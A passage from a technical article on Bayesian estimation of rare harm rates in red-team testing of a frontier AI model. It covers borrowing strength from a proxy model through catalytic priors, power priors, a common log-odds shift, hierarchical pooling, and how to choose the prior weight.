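Using an outside proxy avoids using the frontier trials twice, which O'Hagan and Ročková object to in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*. A simpler model fitted to those trials, with half a failure added, predicts a failure rate of 0.25% after 200 trials without a failure. It would have predicted 0.98% after 50 and 0.025% after 2,000, so this "prior" rate depends on how many trials the tester runs. A proxy rate of 0.2% doesn't change with the number of frontier trials.

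The refitted version has the advantage that its simpler model is fitted to the frontier trials, so its overall rate can't stray far from what those trials support. Its main risk is understating real differences between categories. An external proxy can have the wrong overall rate, and running it on more prompts will never reveal the error.

*Synthetic Priors* classifies the catalytic prior as "data-adaptive" and contrasts it with priors supplied by experts, which bring in outside knowledge. Using an external proxy, such as a cheaper model, makes the catalytic prior more like an expert's, because the proxy adds outside information that may be wrong. The proxy can also cover attack types that nobody has tried on the frontier model, for which a model fitted to the frontier trials has no data.

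Testers would again be using the frontier results twice if they adjusted q after seeing them, for example by halving it because the frontier model looks safer. They should either fix q in advance or set aside some frontier trials for the adjustment and leave those out of the final estimate. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules before looking at the outcomes, but still had to correct two mistakes afterwards. One was a copying error that had put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Testers should therefore check the source of q as carefully as they check the frontier trials.

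### One category from start to finish

For a single harm category, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose the prompts.** Define the category and the judge, then draw a large set of prompts from one distribution. Pick 200 at random for the frontier model.
2. **Run and judge the proxy.** Take one output per prompt. In this example the proxy produces 40 harmful outputs in 20,000 trials, so q = 0.2%. People should check those 40 by hand, because a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs would contribute about 20 of them.
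3. **Smooth the rate.** The half-count formula (x + ½)/(N + 1), with x failures in N trials, gives 0.2025%. With 40 failures this makes no practical difference, so the example keeps 0.2%.
4. **Add the synthetic trials.** With a prior weight τ of 100, a number picked only for illustration, they consist of 0.2 failures and 99.8 harmless outputs.
5. **Update.** Run the frontier model and add its counts. Here it has 0 failures in 200 trials.

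The combined data contain 0.2 failures in 300 trials, a rate of 0.067%. This is a weighted average of the frontier model's observed rate and the proxy's:

$$\frac{200}{300}\times 0\%+\frac{100}{300}\times 0.2\%=0.067\%.$$

Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, study the same kind of average in clinical trials that borrow patient data from earlier trials. The outside data's share of the average, which they call the *effective borrowing weight*, is one third here. If the proxy's true rate differs from the frontier model's, the estimate is biased by a third of the difference.

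The proxy's rate also has sampling error. Forty failures in 20,000 trials are compatible with rates from about 0.14% to 0.27%, which would put the estimate between 0.048% and 0.091%. The catalytic prior treats q as exact, so it ignores this error, but that affects the estimate less than the next choice does.

### Why the scale changes the answer sixfold

The weighted likelihood peaks at 0.067% on either scale. A posterior mean or an upper limit also depends on the *baseline*, the prior before the synthetic data are added. A baseline flat in the log-odds adds nothing, one flat in the rate adds one failure and one harmless output, and the Jeffreys prior adds half a failure and half a harmless output.

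| Baseline | Posterior | Mean of θ | θ lies below this with 95% probability | Probability that θ exceeds the proxy's 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in log-odds | Beta(0.2, 299.8) | 0.067% | 0.34% | 10% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(0.7, 300.3) | 0.23% | 0.79% | 39% |
| Flat in the rate | Beta(1.2, 300.8) | 0.40% | 1.11% | 64% |

All three rows use the same proxy, frontier trials and τ. The means in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of six because one posterior includes 0.2 imagined failures and the other includes 1.2. The frontier trials add no failures, so the baseline's single failure outweighs the proxy's entire contribution.

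The baselines differ at very low rates. A baseline that is flat in the log-odds gives the range from 0.01% to 0.1% about as much probability as the range from 0.1% to 1%, and so on for each tenfold step toward zero. One that is flat in the rate gives each range a tenth of the probability of the range above it. The frontier trials can't show which baseline fits better at these rates, because a model with a rate of 0.01% would pass 200 trials 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.001% would pass them 99.8% of the time.

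The scale also determines how much the estimate depends on the proxy. If the proxy had been ten times safer, with q = 0.02%, the log-odds estimate would also drop tenfold, to 0.0067%, while the flat-rate estimate would drop only from 0.40% to 0.34%. With a small τ, the flat-rate version barely uses the proxy.

But the log-odds version puts half of its posterior probability below 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000, even though the proxy failed once in every 500 trials and 200 frontier trials are too few to show that the frontier model is that much safer. This happens because the prior includes only a fifth of a synthetic failure, which is too little to rule out very low rates.

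Most testers who trust a proxy probably believe that the frontier model's rate is at most a few times higher or lower than the proxy's. Neither version expresses this belief. Before any frontier trials, the log-odds version gives a 24% probability that the frontier model has a higher rate than the proxy, and the flat-rate version gives 88%. A Beta prior concentrated around 0.2% would need several imagined failures, which would require a τ in the thousands and so outweigh the 200 real trials.

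The choice of scale changes how many frontier trials a tester needs. Suppose a release rule requires 95% probability that θ is below 0.5%. If the frontier model never fails, satisfying the rule takes about 107 frontier trials with the log-odds version and about 572 with the flat-rate version. The classical upper bound, which uses no prior, requires 598. The proxy's 20,000 trials therefore save the tester about 26 frontier trials on the flat-rate scale and seem to save almost 500 on the log-odds scale, though much of that larger saving comes from the baseline.

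Engineers who validate automated driving have faced the same problem. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) finds that a Jeffreys prior reduces the amount of real-world driving needed to demonstrate safety, but warns that this prior favours rates near zero. A flat prior gives no reduction, because the requirement in the paper's base model is already based on one.

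For a safety claim, the Jeffreys row is a reasonable compromise, and a tester could report the other two rows beside it. The log-odds mean is still useful for comparing models or planning a budget, because it changes in proportion to q. A tester shouldn't quote the 0.34% limit as though the trials and the proxy had established it.

### Power priors and expected-posterior priors

Statisticians had other ways to build a prior from outside data long before the catalytic prior. The *power prior* takes a real historical dataset D₀, raises its likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1, and multiplies by a baseline prior π₀:

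$$\pi(\theta)\propto L(\theta;D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta).$$

Li and Huang point out that if historical data replace the synthetic data, their catalytic estimator becomes the peak of a power-prior posterior with a flat baseline and a₀ = τ/M. The 20,000 proxy trials in the worked example are real records, so a₀ is 100/20,000, or 0.005, and each proxy trial counts as 1/200 of a frontier trial. Multiplying the 40 failures and 19,960 harmless outputs by 0.005 gives 0.2 and 99.8, the same as the earlier synthetic counts. The two methods are therefore the same for a single rate, but the power prior has the advantage of making the baseline explicit.

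Power priors and catalytic priors behave differently in a regression with many categories. A power prior uses the proxy's raw outcomes, including those from any category in which the proxy never failed, so it can have the same separation problem as the frontier data. It also needs proxy data that cover enough combinations of covariates. Huang and colleagues note that a power prior is proper only if the covariates in the historical or current data are linearly independent. A catalytic prior can use any combinations the tester chooses, with predicted probabilities in place of raw outcomes.

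Li and Huang also describe a hybrid method by Hector and Martin (2024) that fits a regression to the outside data and replaces the recorded outcomes with the fitted probabilities. The result is a catalytic prior whose simpler model is a regression on the proxy's results.

The *expected-posterior prior* is an average of the posteriors from many imagined datasets. The tester draws each small dataset from the proxy's distribution and works out the posterior it would give. With 100 imagined trials per dataset and a failure rate of 0.2%, 82% of the datasets contain no failures, 16% contain one and 2% contain more. If the baseline prior is flat in the rate and the 200 frontier trials produce no failures, the final posterior mean is 0.35%, compared with 0.40% for the catalytic prior. It is lower because the frontier results increase the weight on the imagined datasets without failures.

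The expected-posterior prior does not work on the log-odds scale, because each imagined dataset without a failure gives an improper posterior, which cannot be included in an average. The catalytic prior avoids this by averaging the log-likelihoods first, which gives it a constant 0.2 failures instead of usually none and occasionally one. O'Hagan and Ročková describe the result as a single typical imaginary dataset. Averaging first is an advantage for rare harms, although it discards the information that the imagined data could have been different.

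O'Hagan and Ročková prefer none of these constructions, because each one makes the AI-generated data obey the same statistical model as the real data, so a mistake in the model harms the analysis twice. They instead use a *Dirichlet process*, a prior over whole data distributions. The prior is centred on the AI's output, and its strength, α, acts like a number of imaginary observations. They apply it to diagnosing six similar skin diseases and labelling galaxy images.

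For a harmful-or-not outcome, a single probability determines the whole distribution, so the Dirichlet process reduces to Beta(αq, α(1 − q)). This is the log-odds catalytic prior with α in place of τ. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to a single category, where there is hardly any model to misspecify, though it matters more for regressions.

### When the proxy never fails

Suppose the proxy had produced no harmful outputs in its 20,000 trials. Then q = 0, and the log-odds prior is Beta(0, 100), whose density is proportional to

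$$\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{99}.$$

Near zero, each tenfold decrease in the harm rate adds the same area under this curve. These decreases can continue forever, so the total area is infinite and the prior is improper. Adding 200 frontier trials without a failure gives Beta(0, 300), which is also improper. A single frontier failure would make the posterior proper, but the method is meant for cases where there are none.

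The half-count formula makes the prior proper, but only barely, and the resulting upper limit on the harm rate is absurdly low. Williams and colleagues use the formula for categories with zero counts, where it keeps the ratios between predicted and actual rates finite. Here it gives q = 0.5/20,001, or 0.0025%, which amounts to 0.0025 synthetic failures when τ = 100. The posterior mean is 0.00083%, about 1 in 120,000, but the 95% upper limit is about 2 in a trillion, far lower than 200 frontier trials and 20,000 proxy trials can justify.

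What went wrong is the order of operations. The tester added half a failure to the proxy's count, and the prior weight then shrank it by a factor of 200 along with everything else. Adding the half-failure after the weighting, as the Jeffreys baseline does, keeps it at full strength:

| Treatment of zero proxy failures | Posterior | Mean of θ | θ lies below this with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
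| Flat in log-odds, no correction | Beta(0, 300) | none | none |
| Flat in log-odds, half-count in q | Beta(0.0025, 299.9975) | 0.00083% | 0.0000000002% |
| Jeffreys baseline | Beta(0.5, 300.5) | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Flat in the rate | Beta(1, 301) | 0.33% | 0.99% |

A more pessimistic q doesn't fix the log-odds version. By the rule of three, 20,000 trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 0.015% on the proxy's rate. If the tester enters that limit as q, the 95% limit for the frontier model is 0.006%, which is tighter than the proxy's even though the proxy had a hundred times as many trials as the frontier model.

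With the Jeffreys or flat-rate baseline, the proxy's failure-free results in this harm category only add 100 harmless trials to the frontier model's 200. To learn more, the tester needs a proxy that sometimes fails, such as a weaker model or one with fewer safeguards. But the less the proxy resembles the frontier model, the harder it is to defend its rate as a prediction. Alternatively, the tester can keep the same proxy and fit a regression to its results across several harm categories, so that its failures in other categories give a small but non-zero prediction for this one.

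## Estimating several harm categories together

Red-team campaigns usually cover several harm categories at once, and failures in one can help to estimate the rates in the others. Suppose a tester runs 100 trials in each of five categories. The frontier model fails twice in fraud and never in malware, illegal drugs, explosives or poisons. The proxy has measured rates of 4%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% in the same five categories. (All of these numbers are invented.)

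### One coefficient per category

The simplest working model gives each category k its own log-odds of failure:

$$\log\frac{\theta_k}{1-\theta_k}=\beta_k.$$

With x_k failures in n_k trials, the maximum likelihood estimate is

$$\hat\beta_k=\log\frac{x_k}{n_k-x_k}.$$

For fraud, the estimated log-odds are log(2/98), or −3.9, a rate of 2%. The other four categories show separation, so their estimates are minus infinity.

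Regression software often codes categories differently, with an intercept for one reference category and a coefficient for each other category's difference from it. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020) show in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* that if the reference category has no failures, none of the coefficients has an estimate. If a tester happened to pick poisons as the reference, even the coefficient for fraud would have no estimate.

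Their paper is about a common remedy, the ridge penalty, which charges the fit for large coefficients. With one coefficient per category and a penalty of strength λ, the estimated rate is approximately

$$\frac{x_k+2\lambda}{n_k+4\lambda}.$$

The ridge estimate is finite for any λ above zero, but it moves toward 50% as λ grows, which is the wrong direction for a rare harm. If the model has an unpenalized intercept, the estimates move toward the overall failure rate instead. So the rate that the ridge penalty pulls estimates toward depends on how the tester codes the categories. By contrast, Huang and colleagues point out that two analysts who code the same categories differently get equivalent catalytic priors, because the synthetic trials are the same either way.

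Adding τ synthetic trials per category, at the proxy's rate q_k, changes the estimate to

$$\hat\beta_k=\log\frac{x_k+\tau q_k}{n_k-x_k+\tau(1-q_k)}.$$

With τ = 100, malware gets 2 synthetic failures and 98 synthetic harmless outputs, so its log-odds become log(2/198), or −4.6, and its estimated rate is 1%. Poisons get only a tenth of a synthetic failure, but that is enough for finite log-odds and an estimated rate of 0.05%. Fractional responses matter even more with several categories, because random 0s and 1s would have to include a failure in every category. Li and Huang prove a bound on the chance that the synthetic data are separated, in which the rarest category determines how many synthetic rows are needed.

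So far the regression is equivalent to five separate analyses. Each category has its own coefficient, trials and synthetic trials, so the two fraud failures have no effect on the estimate for poisons. The categories must be linked before trials in one can affect the estimates for the others.

### Level and pattern

At the proxy's rates, we would expect the frontier model to fail 7.6 times in the 500 trials, with a 1.8% chance of two or fewer failures. It failed twice. The proxy probably fails too often to be a good stand-in, so the estimates above are probably too high as well. Together they imply 4.8 failures per 500 trials, more than twice the number observed.

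The proxy is still worth keeping, because it supplies both a *level*, which is how often it fails overall, and a *pattern*, which is how its failure rates compare across categories, such as the 40-to-1 ratio between fraud and poisons. A proxy can have the wrong level and still have a useful pattern. For example, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates for seven models on requests in a broad category called "harm and misuse". The rates ranged from 0.5% to 17%, yet this was the most easily broken of the broad categories for every model.

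The frontier trials can also replace the proxy's information about the level more easily than its information about the pattern. The level is a single number, and all 500 trials help estimate it. The pattern takes four more numbers, and four of the five categories have no failures to estimate them from. It therefore makes sense to take the pattern from the proxy and the level from the frontier model.

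### Fitting the common shift

To do this, the tester adds the same amount δ to the proxy's log-odds in every category:

$$\log\frac{\tilde q_k}{1-\tilde q_k}=\log\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}+\delta.$$

This multiplies the odds of failure by e^δ everywhere. When rates are low, odds and rates are nearly equal, so it multiplies the rates by about the same factor. The tester fits δ to the frontier trials by maximum likelihood, which comes down to choosing the δ that makes the expected number of failures equal the observed number:

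$$\sum_k n_k\,\tilde q_k=\sum_k x_k.$$

Here the factor is 0.26, close to the simple ratio 2/7.6. The tester then draws the synthetic data from the shifted rates q̃_k and carries on as before, again with τ = 100 per category:

| Category | Proxy rate | Frontier failures in 100 | Estimate, proxy unshifted | Shifted proxy rate | Estimate, proxy shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4% | 2 | 3.0% | 1.06% | 1.53% |
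| Malware | 2% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.52% | 0.26% |
| Illegal drugs | 1% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| Explosives | 0.5% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.13% | 0.065% |
| Poisons | 0.1% | 0 | 0.05% | 0.026% | 0.013% |

The estimates are posterior means of the harm rates under a baseline prior that is flat in the log-odds. With the shift, they give an expected total of exactly two failures, the number the tester saw.

Medical statisticians do the same thing when they move a prognostic model to a new group of patients. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a paper on stroke patients, calls it "recalibration in the large" and recommends it when the outcome may be more or less common in the new group. It can be run as a logistic regression in which only the intercept is estimated. The old model's log-odds enter as an *offset*, a term whose coefficient is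 fixed at 1. The ranking of patients by risk, or here of categories, stays the same, as *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* notes for the equivalent update to survival models.

The shift also returns the method to the original catalytic recipe, in which the analyst fits the simpler model to the observed data. The simpler model is now the shifted proxy, with δ as its only free parameter. The census version, whose only free parameter was the overall share of ones, is a special case of the shifted proxy. If the proxy had the same rate in every category, the shift would give all five categories the frontier model's overall rate of 0.4%, whatever the proxy's rate was.

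The recipe's earlier drawback also returns, because the two fraud failures now count once in the likelihood and again in setting the level of the prior. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* objects to this double use of data. One could try to avoid it by fitting each category's shift only to the other four, but this is impossible for fraud because the other four have no failures.

A bigger concern is that two failures give very little information about the level. The calculation above treats the common factor as known to be 0.26, but its exact 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.94. Over that range, the estimate for poisons goes from 0.0016% to 0.047%. Upper limits are even more fragile. On the log-odds scale, the 95% limit for poisons is about 0.04%, though the 100 poisons trials alone would support no limit below 2.95%. The Jeffreys baseline instead gives about 1%, which is much easier to defend.

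If the pattern can be trusted, the tester can learn the level faster by concentrating on the category where failures are most common. At the shifted rates, 500 trials spread evenly across the categories should produce two failures, while 500 fraud trials should produce about five. But running only fraud trials leaves none for checking the pattern, so I expect most testers to run some trials in other categories too.

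### What the shift assumes

A common shift assumes the frontier model's odds of failure differ from the proxy's by the same factor in every category. This is plausible if the models differ mainly in how readily they refuse. It is much less plausible if the developer has added safeguards for particular categories, or if some harms require knowledge that only the frontier model has.

In regression terms, the assumption is that model and category do not interact. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found a similar kind of interaction when it compared eight model releases: the differences between them depended on whether the prompts were text-only or multimodal. The interaction for GPT-5 was −2.15 in log-odds, so the odds ratio between GPT-5 and the reference model, GPT-4o, changed by a factor of about 8.6 between the two kinds of prompt. This result concerns harm ratings across prompt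 formats rather than harm categories, but a change that large between two categories would make the estimates in the table badly wrong.

A category that departs from the common pattern gets the worst estimate. Suppose the frontier model is about four times safer than the proxy everywhere except in poisons, where it is far more capable at chemistry and has a true harm rate of 1%. There is still a 37% chance that 100 poisons trials would produce no failures, and the tester would then report a rate of 0.013%, almost 80 times too low. Without the shift, the estimate would have been 0.05%, which is 20 times too low. The shift makes the poisons estimate worse because it applies an improvement that the frontier model made only in other categories.

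This happens because some categories influence the shift δ much more than others. Fraud and malware account for 6 of the 7.6 failures expected at the proxy's rates, so they largely determine δ. Poisons account for only 0.1, so the poisons trials hardly affect δ, even though it applies to poisons in full. This is a problem because the rarest harms are often the most serious.

The frontier trials can sometimes expose the problem. Under the shifted rates, the chance of at least one failure in 100 poisons trials is 2.5%, so even one would be a reason to doubt the pattern. The calculation wouldn't flag this, so a tester has to look at the individual categories to notice. It would raise the common factor from 0.26 to 0.39 and the poisons estimate to 0.52%. It would also raise the malware estimate from 0.26% to 0.39%, although nothing about malware had changed. In the original example, the individual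 categories give no such warning, because both failures should land in fraud about 28% of the time if the pattern holds, but that is far from proof that it does.

Multiplying the proxy's log-odds by a slope before adding δ would stretch or compress the pattern to fit the data. The stroke paper calls this logistic recalibration. Here the slope has no finite estimate, which is separation again. Both failures are in fraud, the category with the highest proxy rate. A steeper slope therefore always fits better, as it pushes the other four rates toward zero while fraud stays at 2%. A slope may not help anyway when the pattern itself is wrong. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple updates of either kind are difficult when the predictors' effects differ between the old and new populations, and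 that researchers may have to re-estimate the individual effects. For a tester, re-estimating them means estimating each category from its own trials, which the budget didn't allow.

### No failures in any category

If the frontier model had passed all 500 trials, the shift would fail. The expected number of failures would have to equal zero, so δ would go to minus infinity and every shifted rate would be zero. The synthetic data would then contain no failures, and the prior would be improper. The proxy would still provide the pattern of rates, but the trials would not provide a nonzero overall level to scale it to.

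Five hundred trials without a failure put the common factor below 0.39 at 95% confidence. They give no lower bound, so any point estimate needs an assumption from outside the frontier trials. One option is to add half a failure to the total, which gives a factor of 0.064. Another is to put a normal prior on δ, centred on zero, with a 68% probability that the frontier model's odds are within a factor of three of the proxy's. This gives a posterior peak at a factor of 0.18. The two factors differ almost threefold, and so do the resulting estimates for every category.

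Putting a prior on δ seems the better option, because the tester then has to state how similar the two models should be. The tester could instead add a sixth category, a milder and more common harm on which the frontier model does fail, and fit the level there. The estimate would then depend on the assumption that the shift carries over from mild harms to serious ones, which may be where that assumption is least safe.

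### Pooling without a proxy

Testers can also link the categories without any proxy. A *hierarchical model* treats the categories' log-odds as draws from a shared distribution,

$$\beta_k\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\mu,\sigma^2),$$

and estimates μ and σ along with the individual β_k. If σ is small, the categories resemble one another, and the model pulls each estimate strongly toward the average. If σ is large, it mostly leaves them alone. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

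*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a software package for fitting such models to AI evaluations. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all questions gives much more weight to reasoning because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance falls midway between the two scores. A plain average would have the same problem if a red-team tester ran most of the trials in one harm category.

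The method is also meant for small datasets. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared it with three alternatives. The method's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. According to the paper, hierarchical models are still rarely used in AI evaluation.

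These tests measured capabilities, though, and the priors in the *HiBayES* examples suit success rates near the middle of the range. The priors for Claude's coding and reasoning scores centre the average rate on 50% and give most weight to very small differences between domains. With thousands of questions per domain, these choices hardly affect the estimates. With two failures in 500 red-team trials, the same priors would give all five categories an estimate of about 0.8%, twice the observed overall rate, because their effect is roughly that of adding two failures to the data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior predicts before using it, and a tester who did so would see that these priors need replacing for rare harms.

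A simple version of pooling gives every category 100 synthetic trials at the frontier model's overall rate of 0.4%, as the census method would. The estimate is then 1.2% for fraud and 0.2% for each of the other four categories, including poisons. The fraud estimate is close to the shifted proxy's 1.53%, but the poisons estimate is 15 times the shifted proxy's 0.013%. Both methods fit the same two failures, so the frontier trials don't show which is better. In the scenario where the true poisons rate was 1%, pooling would underestimate it by a factor of five and the shifted proxy by a factor of almost 80. If the proxy's pattern is right, pooling greatly overstates the danger from poisons.

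A full hierarchical model would also estimate how strongly to pool, but the data contain very little information about this. With the average held at 0.4%, the likelihood of the observed results varies less than twofold as the weight of the shared rate goes from 10 trials per category to infinity. In practice, the prior on σ would determine how strongly the model pools.

Both methods should also allow for outcomes that vary more than the binomial distribution predicts. Buran and Čadek found this extra variation in repeated runs of AI benchmarks, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. Luettgau and colleagues found a similar pattern in GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, where models tended to pass or fail a task on every attempt. In both cases a *Beta-Binomial* model, which lets the success rate vary, fitted better. If a tester samples the same prompts repeatedly, 100 trials in a category may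 give only as much information as far fewer independent trials.

### Choosing between them

Pooling without a proxy works better when the tester has many categories, expects their rates to be broadly similar, and has seen failures in several of them. It is also better when the only available proxy is too different from the frontier model for its relative rates across categories to be credible. The shifted proxy is better when rates probably differ by orders of magnitude, because pooling then pulls the rare categories toward an average dominated by the common ones. Using the shifted proxy requires some evidence that its relative rates hold for the frontier model, and at least a few frontier failures to set the overall level. If there are no frontier failures, a closely related proxy, such as the frontier model's previous release, may be worth using unshifted.

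The two approaches can also be combined:

$$\log\frac{\theta_k}{1-\theta_k}=\log\frac{q_k}{1-q_k}+\delta+u_k,\qquad u_k\sim\mathrm{Normal}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here u_k is category k's departure from the proxy's pattern. Setting σ to zero makes every category follow the shifted proxy exactly, and a larger σ allows larger departures. If the proxy's rates are all equal, the model reduces to ordinary pooling. With a prior on δ, the model also includes uncertainty about the level in each category's estimate, whereas the plain shift ignores it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, predicting one model's capabilities from another's in the same family. With as few failures as in the example, the tester would have to choose the priors on δ and σ carefully, since they would largely determine the estimates.

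*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) avoids choosing such priors. Its method first uses the labelled data in each problem to correct a model's predictions, then pulls the corrected estimates toward the original predictions by an amount that the data determine. Li and Ignatiadis prove that this amount becomes optimal as the number of problems grows, but five harm categories are too few to rely on that result. The method also needs the variance of the outcomes in each category, which they estimate from the sample in their real-data experiments. In a category with no failures, that estimate is zero, so the method would treat 100 clean trials as a perfect measurement of a zero harm rate.

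## How much weight the synthetic data should get

Most of the examples above used a prior weight τ of 100, which is simply a round number. For one category on the log-odds scale, with x failures in n frontier trials, the posterior mean is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{x+\tau q}{n+\tau},$$

so τ counts trials in the same units as n. With no failures in 200 trials and a proxy rate of 0.2%, the estimate is 0.001% at τ = 1, 0.067% at τ = 100 and 0.17% at τ = 1,000.

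A larger τ is more cautious in one respect and less cautious in another. It raises the estimate here, because the synthetic data contain the only failures. But it also narrows the posterior around the proxy's rate, which lowers the upper limit. With the Jeffreys baseline, the 95% upper limit falls from 0.95% with no proxy to 0.46% at τ = 1,000. *Synthetic Priors* describes ridge regression and catalytic priors as versions of the same trade-off, in which a single number sets how much bias to accept in return for less random error. In their work on survival models, Li and Huang warn that no value of τ is best in every case.

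### Published rules and the zero-failure result

The simplest rule sets τ equal to p, the number of coefficients in the working model. The census team did this, and Huang and colleagues recommend it as a default. Their justification is that the prior variance of the log-odds, averaged over the synthetic cases, is roughly

$$\frac{p}{\tau\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where μ is the simpler model's overall rate. Setting τ = p cancels the p, so adding covariates doesn't make the prior vaguer. But μ stays in the formula. At μ = 50% the variance is 4, which puts the odds within a factor of about seven of the simpler model's, with 68% probability. At μ = 0.2% the variance is 501, and the factor is about five billion. The approximation is poor that far out, but it gives an idea of how vague the prior is.

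Li and Huang also find that the best τ is of the same order as p. In their simulations, squared error fell and then rose as τ increased, with its minimum in that region. Those regressions had 250 coefficients and no intercept, and the two outcomes were equally common.

The parametric bootstrap from the 2020 simulations picks the τ with the lowest estimated prediction error. Error on the data used for fitting underestimates prediction error, so Huang and colleagues add a correction. They estimate it by fitting the model with a small starting weight τ₀, simulating outcomes from that fit, refitting the model to them, and measuring how closely the new predictions follow the simulated outcomes. They recommend τ₀ = p/4 for logistic regression. If τ₀ is much smaller, a dataset with complete separation produces simulations identical to the real data, and the correction vanishes.

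For a single rare harm, a starting τ of p/4 is already too small. The starting fit has a failure rate of 0.00025%, so only about one in 2,000 simulated sets of 200 trials contains a failure. A few hundred simulations will probably contain none, in which case the rule gives the smallest τ on the analyst's list. With enough simulations to measure the correction accurately, the rule returns roughly the value the analyst started with. Starting from τ = 0.25 gives 0.25, and starting from 100 gives about 125.

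Cross-validation chooses τ without the starting value. It leaves out one trial at a time, fits the model to the others, and scores the prediction for the missing trial. When none of the 200 trials is a failure, the best prediction for every missing trial is zero, so the best τ is zero and the proxy is ignored. If one trial is a failure, then when it is left out, the other 199 contain no failures, and only the synthetic data keep the predicted rate above zero. With the usual logarithmic penalty and q = 0.2%, the best τ is then infinite, which means the frontier trials are ignored.

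Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) show the same jump in ridge regression in *To tune or not to tune*. They constructed two datasets of 100 observations that differed in a single outcome. When a group of 20 had no events, cross-validation picked the smallest available penalty, 10⁻⁶. When that group had one event, it picked the largest, 100. They then simulated 72 settings with 1,000 datasets each. In small or sparse datasets, the tuned penalties were negatively correlated with the best ones, so tuning tended to shrink least where shrinkage would have helped most. Penalties fixed in advance gave more accurate results. Events occurred in 10% or 25% of cases in these simulations, which would be very common for a serious harm.

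Huang and colleagues also got poor results from cross-validation in small samples, though it can work when outcomes are common. Li and Huang used it to set τ in a test on a dataset of breast tumours, more than a third of which were malignant. They used 50 tumours for fitting and 400 others as outside data. Borrowing from the 400 gave a classification error of 6.9%, compared with 7.4% for ridge regression and 7.8% for synthetic data from a fair coin. But the 400 were a random part of the same dataset, so a red-team tester would need a proxy with exactly the frontier model's rates to be in the same position.

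The remaining rule treats τ as unknown and gives it its own prior. For one category, τ averages about 2 under Huang and colleagues' default. It still averages about 2 after 200 trials without a failure, because a small τ allows a wide range of tiny rates, and almost any of them fits that result.

For 0 failures in 200 trials and q = 0.2%, the rules give:

| Rule | τ | Posterior mean of θ |
|---|---|---|
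| Number of coefficients | 1 | 0.001% |
| Bootstrap, default start | 0.25 | 0.00025% |
| Prior on τ, default settings | about 2 | 0.002% |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0 | 0 |

All of these estimates are at least 100 times lower than the proxy's rate, and 200 clean trials can't justify that.

### The best weight for one category

For a single category, we can work out what τ should be if the true rate were known. On average the frontier trials contain nθ failures, so the posterior mean averages (nθ + τq)/(n + τ). Subtracting θ gives the bias:

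$$\mathrm{Bias}=\frac{\tau(q-\theta)}{\tau+n}.$$

The number of failures has variance nθ(1 − θ), and the estimate divides it by n + τ. Adding this variance to the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{\tau^2(q-\theta)^2+n\theta(1-\theta)}{(\tau+n)^2}.$$

The derivative with respect to τ is

$$\frac{2n\left[\tau(q-\theta)^2-\theta(1-\theta)\right]}{(\tau+n)^3},$$

which is zero at

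$$\tau^{*}=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{(q-\theta)^2}.$$

The number of frontier trials n does not appear in τ\*. Putting τ\* back into the formula for the error gives θ(1 − θ)/(n + τ\*), which is the error that n + τ\* real trials would have without any proxy. So τ\* is how many frontier trials the proxy is worth, if squared error is what the tester cares about. With a proxy rate of 0.2%, it takes these values:

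| True frontier rate θ | Best weight τ\* | Bias at n = 200, τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 222 | +0.05 points |
| 0.1% | 999 | +0.03 points |
| 0.2% | unlimited | 0 |
| 0.4% | 996 | −0.07 points |
| 1% | 155 | −0.27 points |
| 2% | 60 | −0.60 points |

These weights are far larger than the published rules give. A proxy that is wrong by a factor of two should still get the weight of about a thousand trials here, because 200 trials measure a rate of 0.1% badly.

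Borrowing doesn't have to use the best weight to help. Its error is below the no-proxy error θ(1 − θ)/n when

$$n\left[\tau^2(q-\theta)^2+n\theta(1-\theta)\right]<\theta(1-\theta)(n+\tau)^2.$$

The terms in n² cancel, and dividing by nτ² leaves

$$(q-\theta)^2<\theta(1-\theta)\left(\frac1n+\frac2\tau\right).$$

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* derives the corresponding condition for ordinary linear regression. In both cases, a prior helps at every sample size if it is close enough to the truth for its strength. Otherwise, it helps only until the real data reach a certain size. If θ is 1% and q is 0.2%, a prior with τ = 100 always helps, while one with τ = 1,000 stops helping at about 224 frontier trials.

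The tester doesn't know θ. Replacing it with the observed rate of zero in the formula for τ\* gives zero, the same unhelpful answer as cross-validation.

One alternative is to decide in advance how different the models could be. Šinkovec and colleagues recommend a method for ridge regression that starts from a plausible range for an odds ratio. If a tester is 95% sure that the frontier model's odds of failure are between a quarter and four times the proxy's, the log-odds should have a prior variance of about 0.5. At q = 0.2%, a Beta prior with that variance has a τ of roughly 1,200, so even a belief that sounds modest gives the synthetic data a lot of weight.

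### Why squared error is a poor guide to safety

Suppose the proxy is useless and predicts a rate of zero for every category. With n = 200 and τ = 100, the condition for borrowing to help becomes

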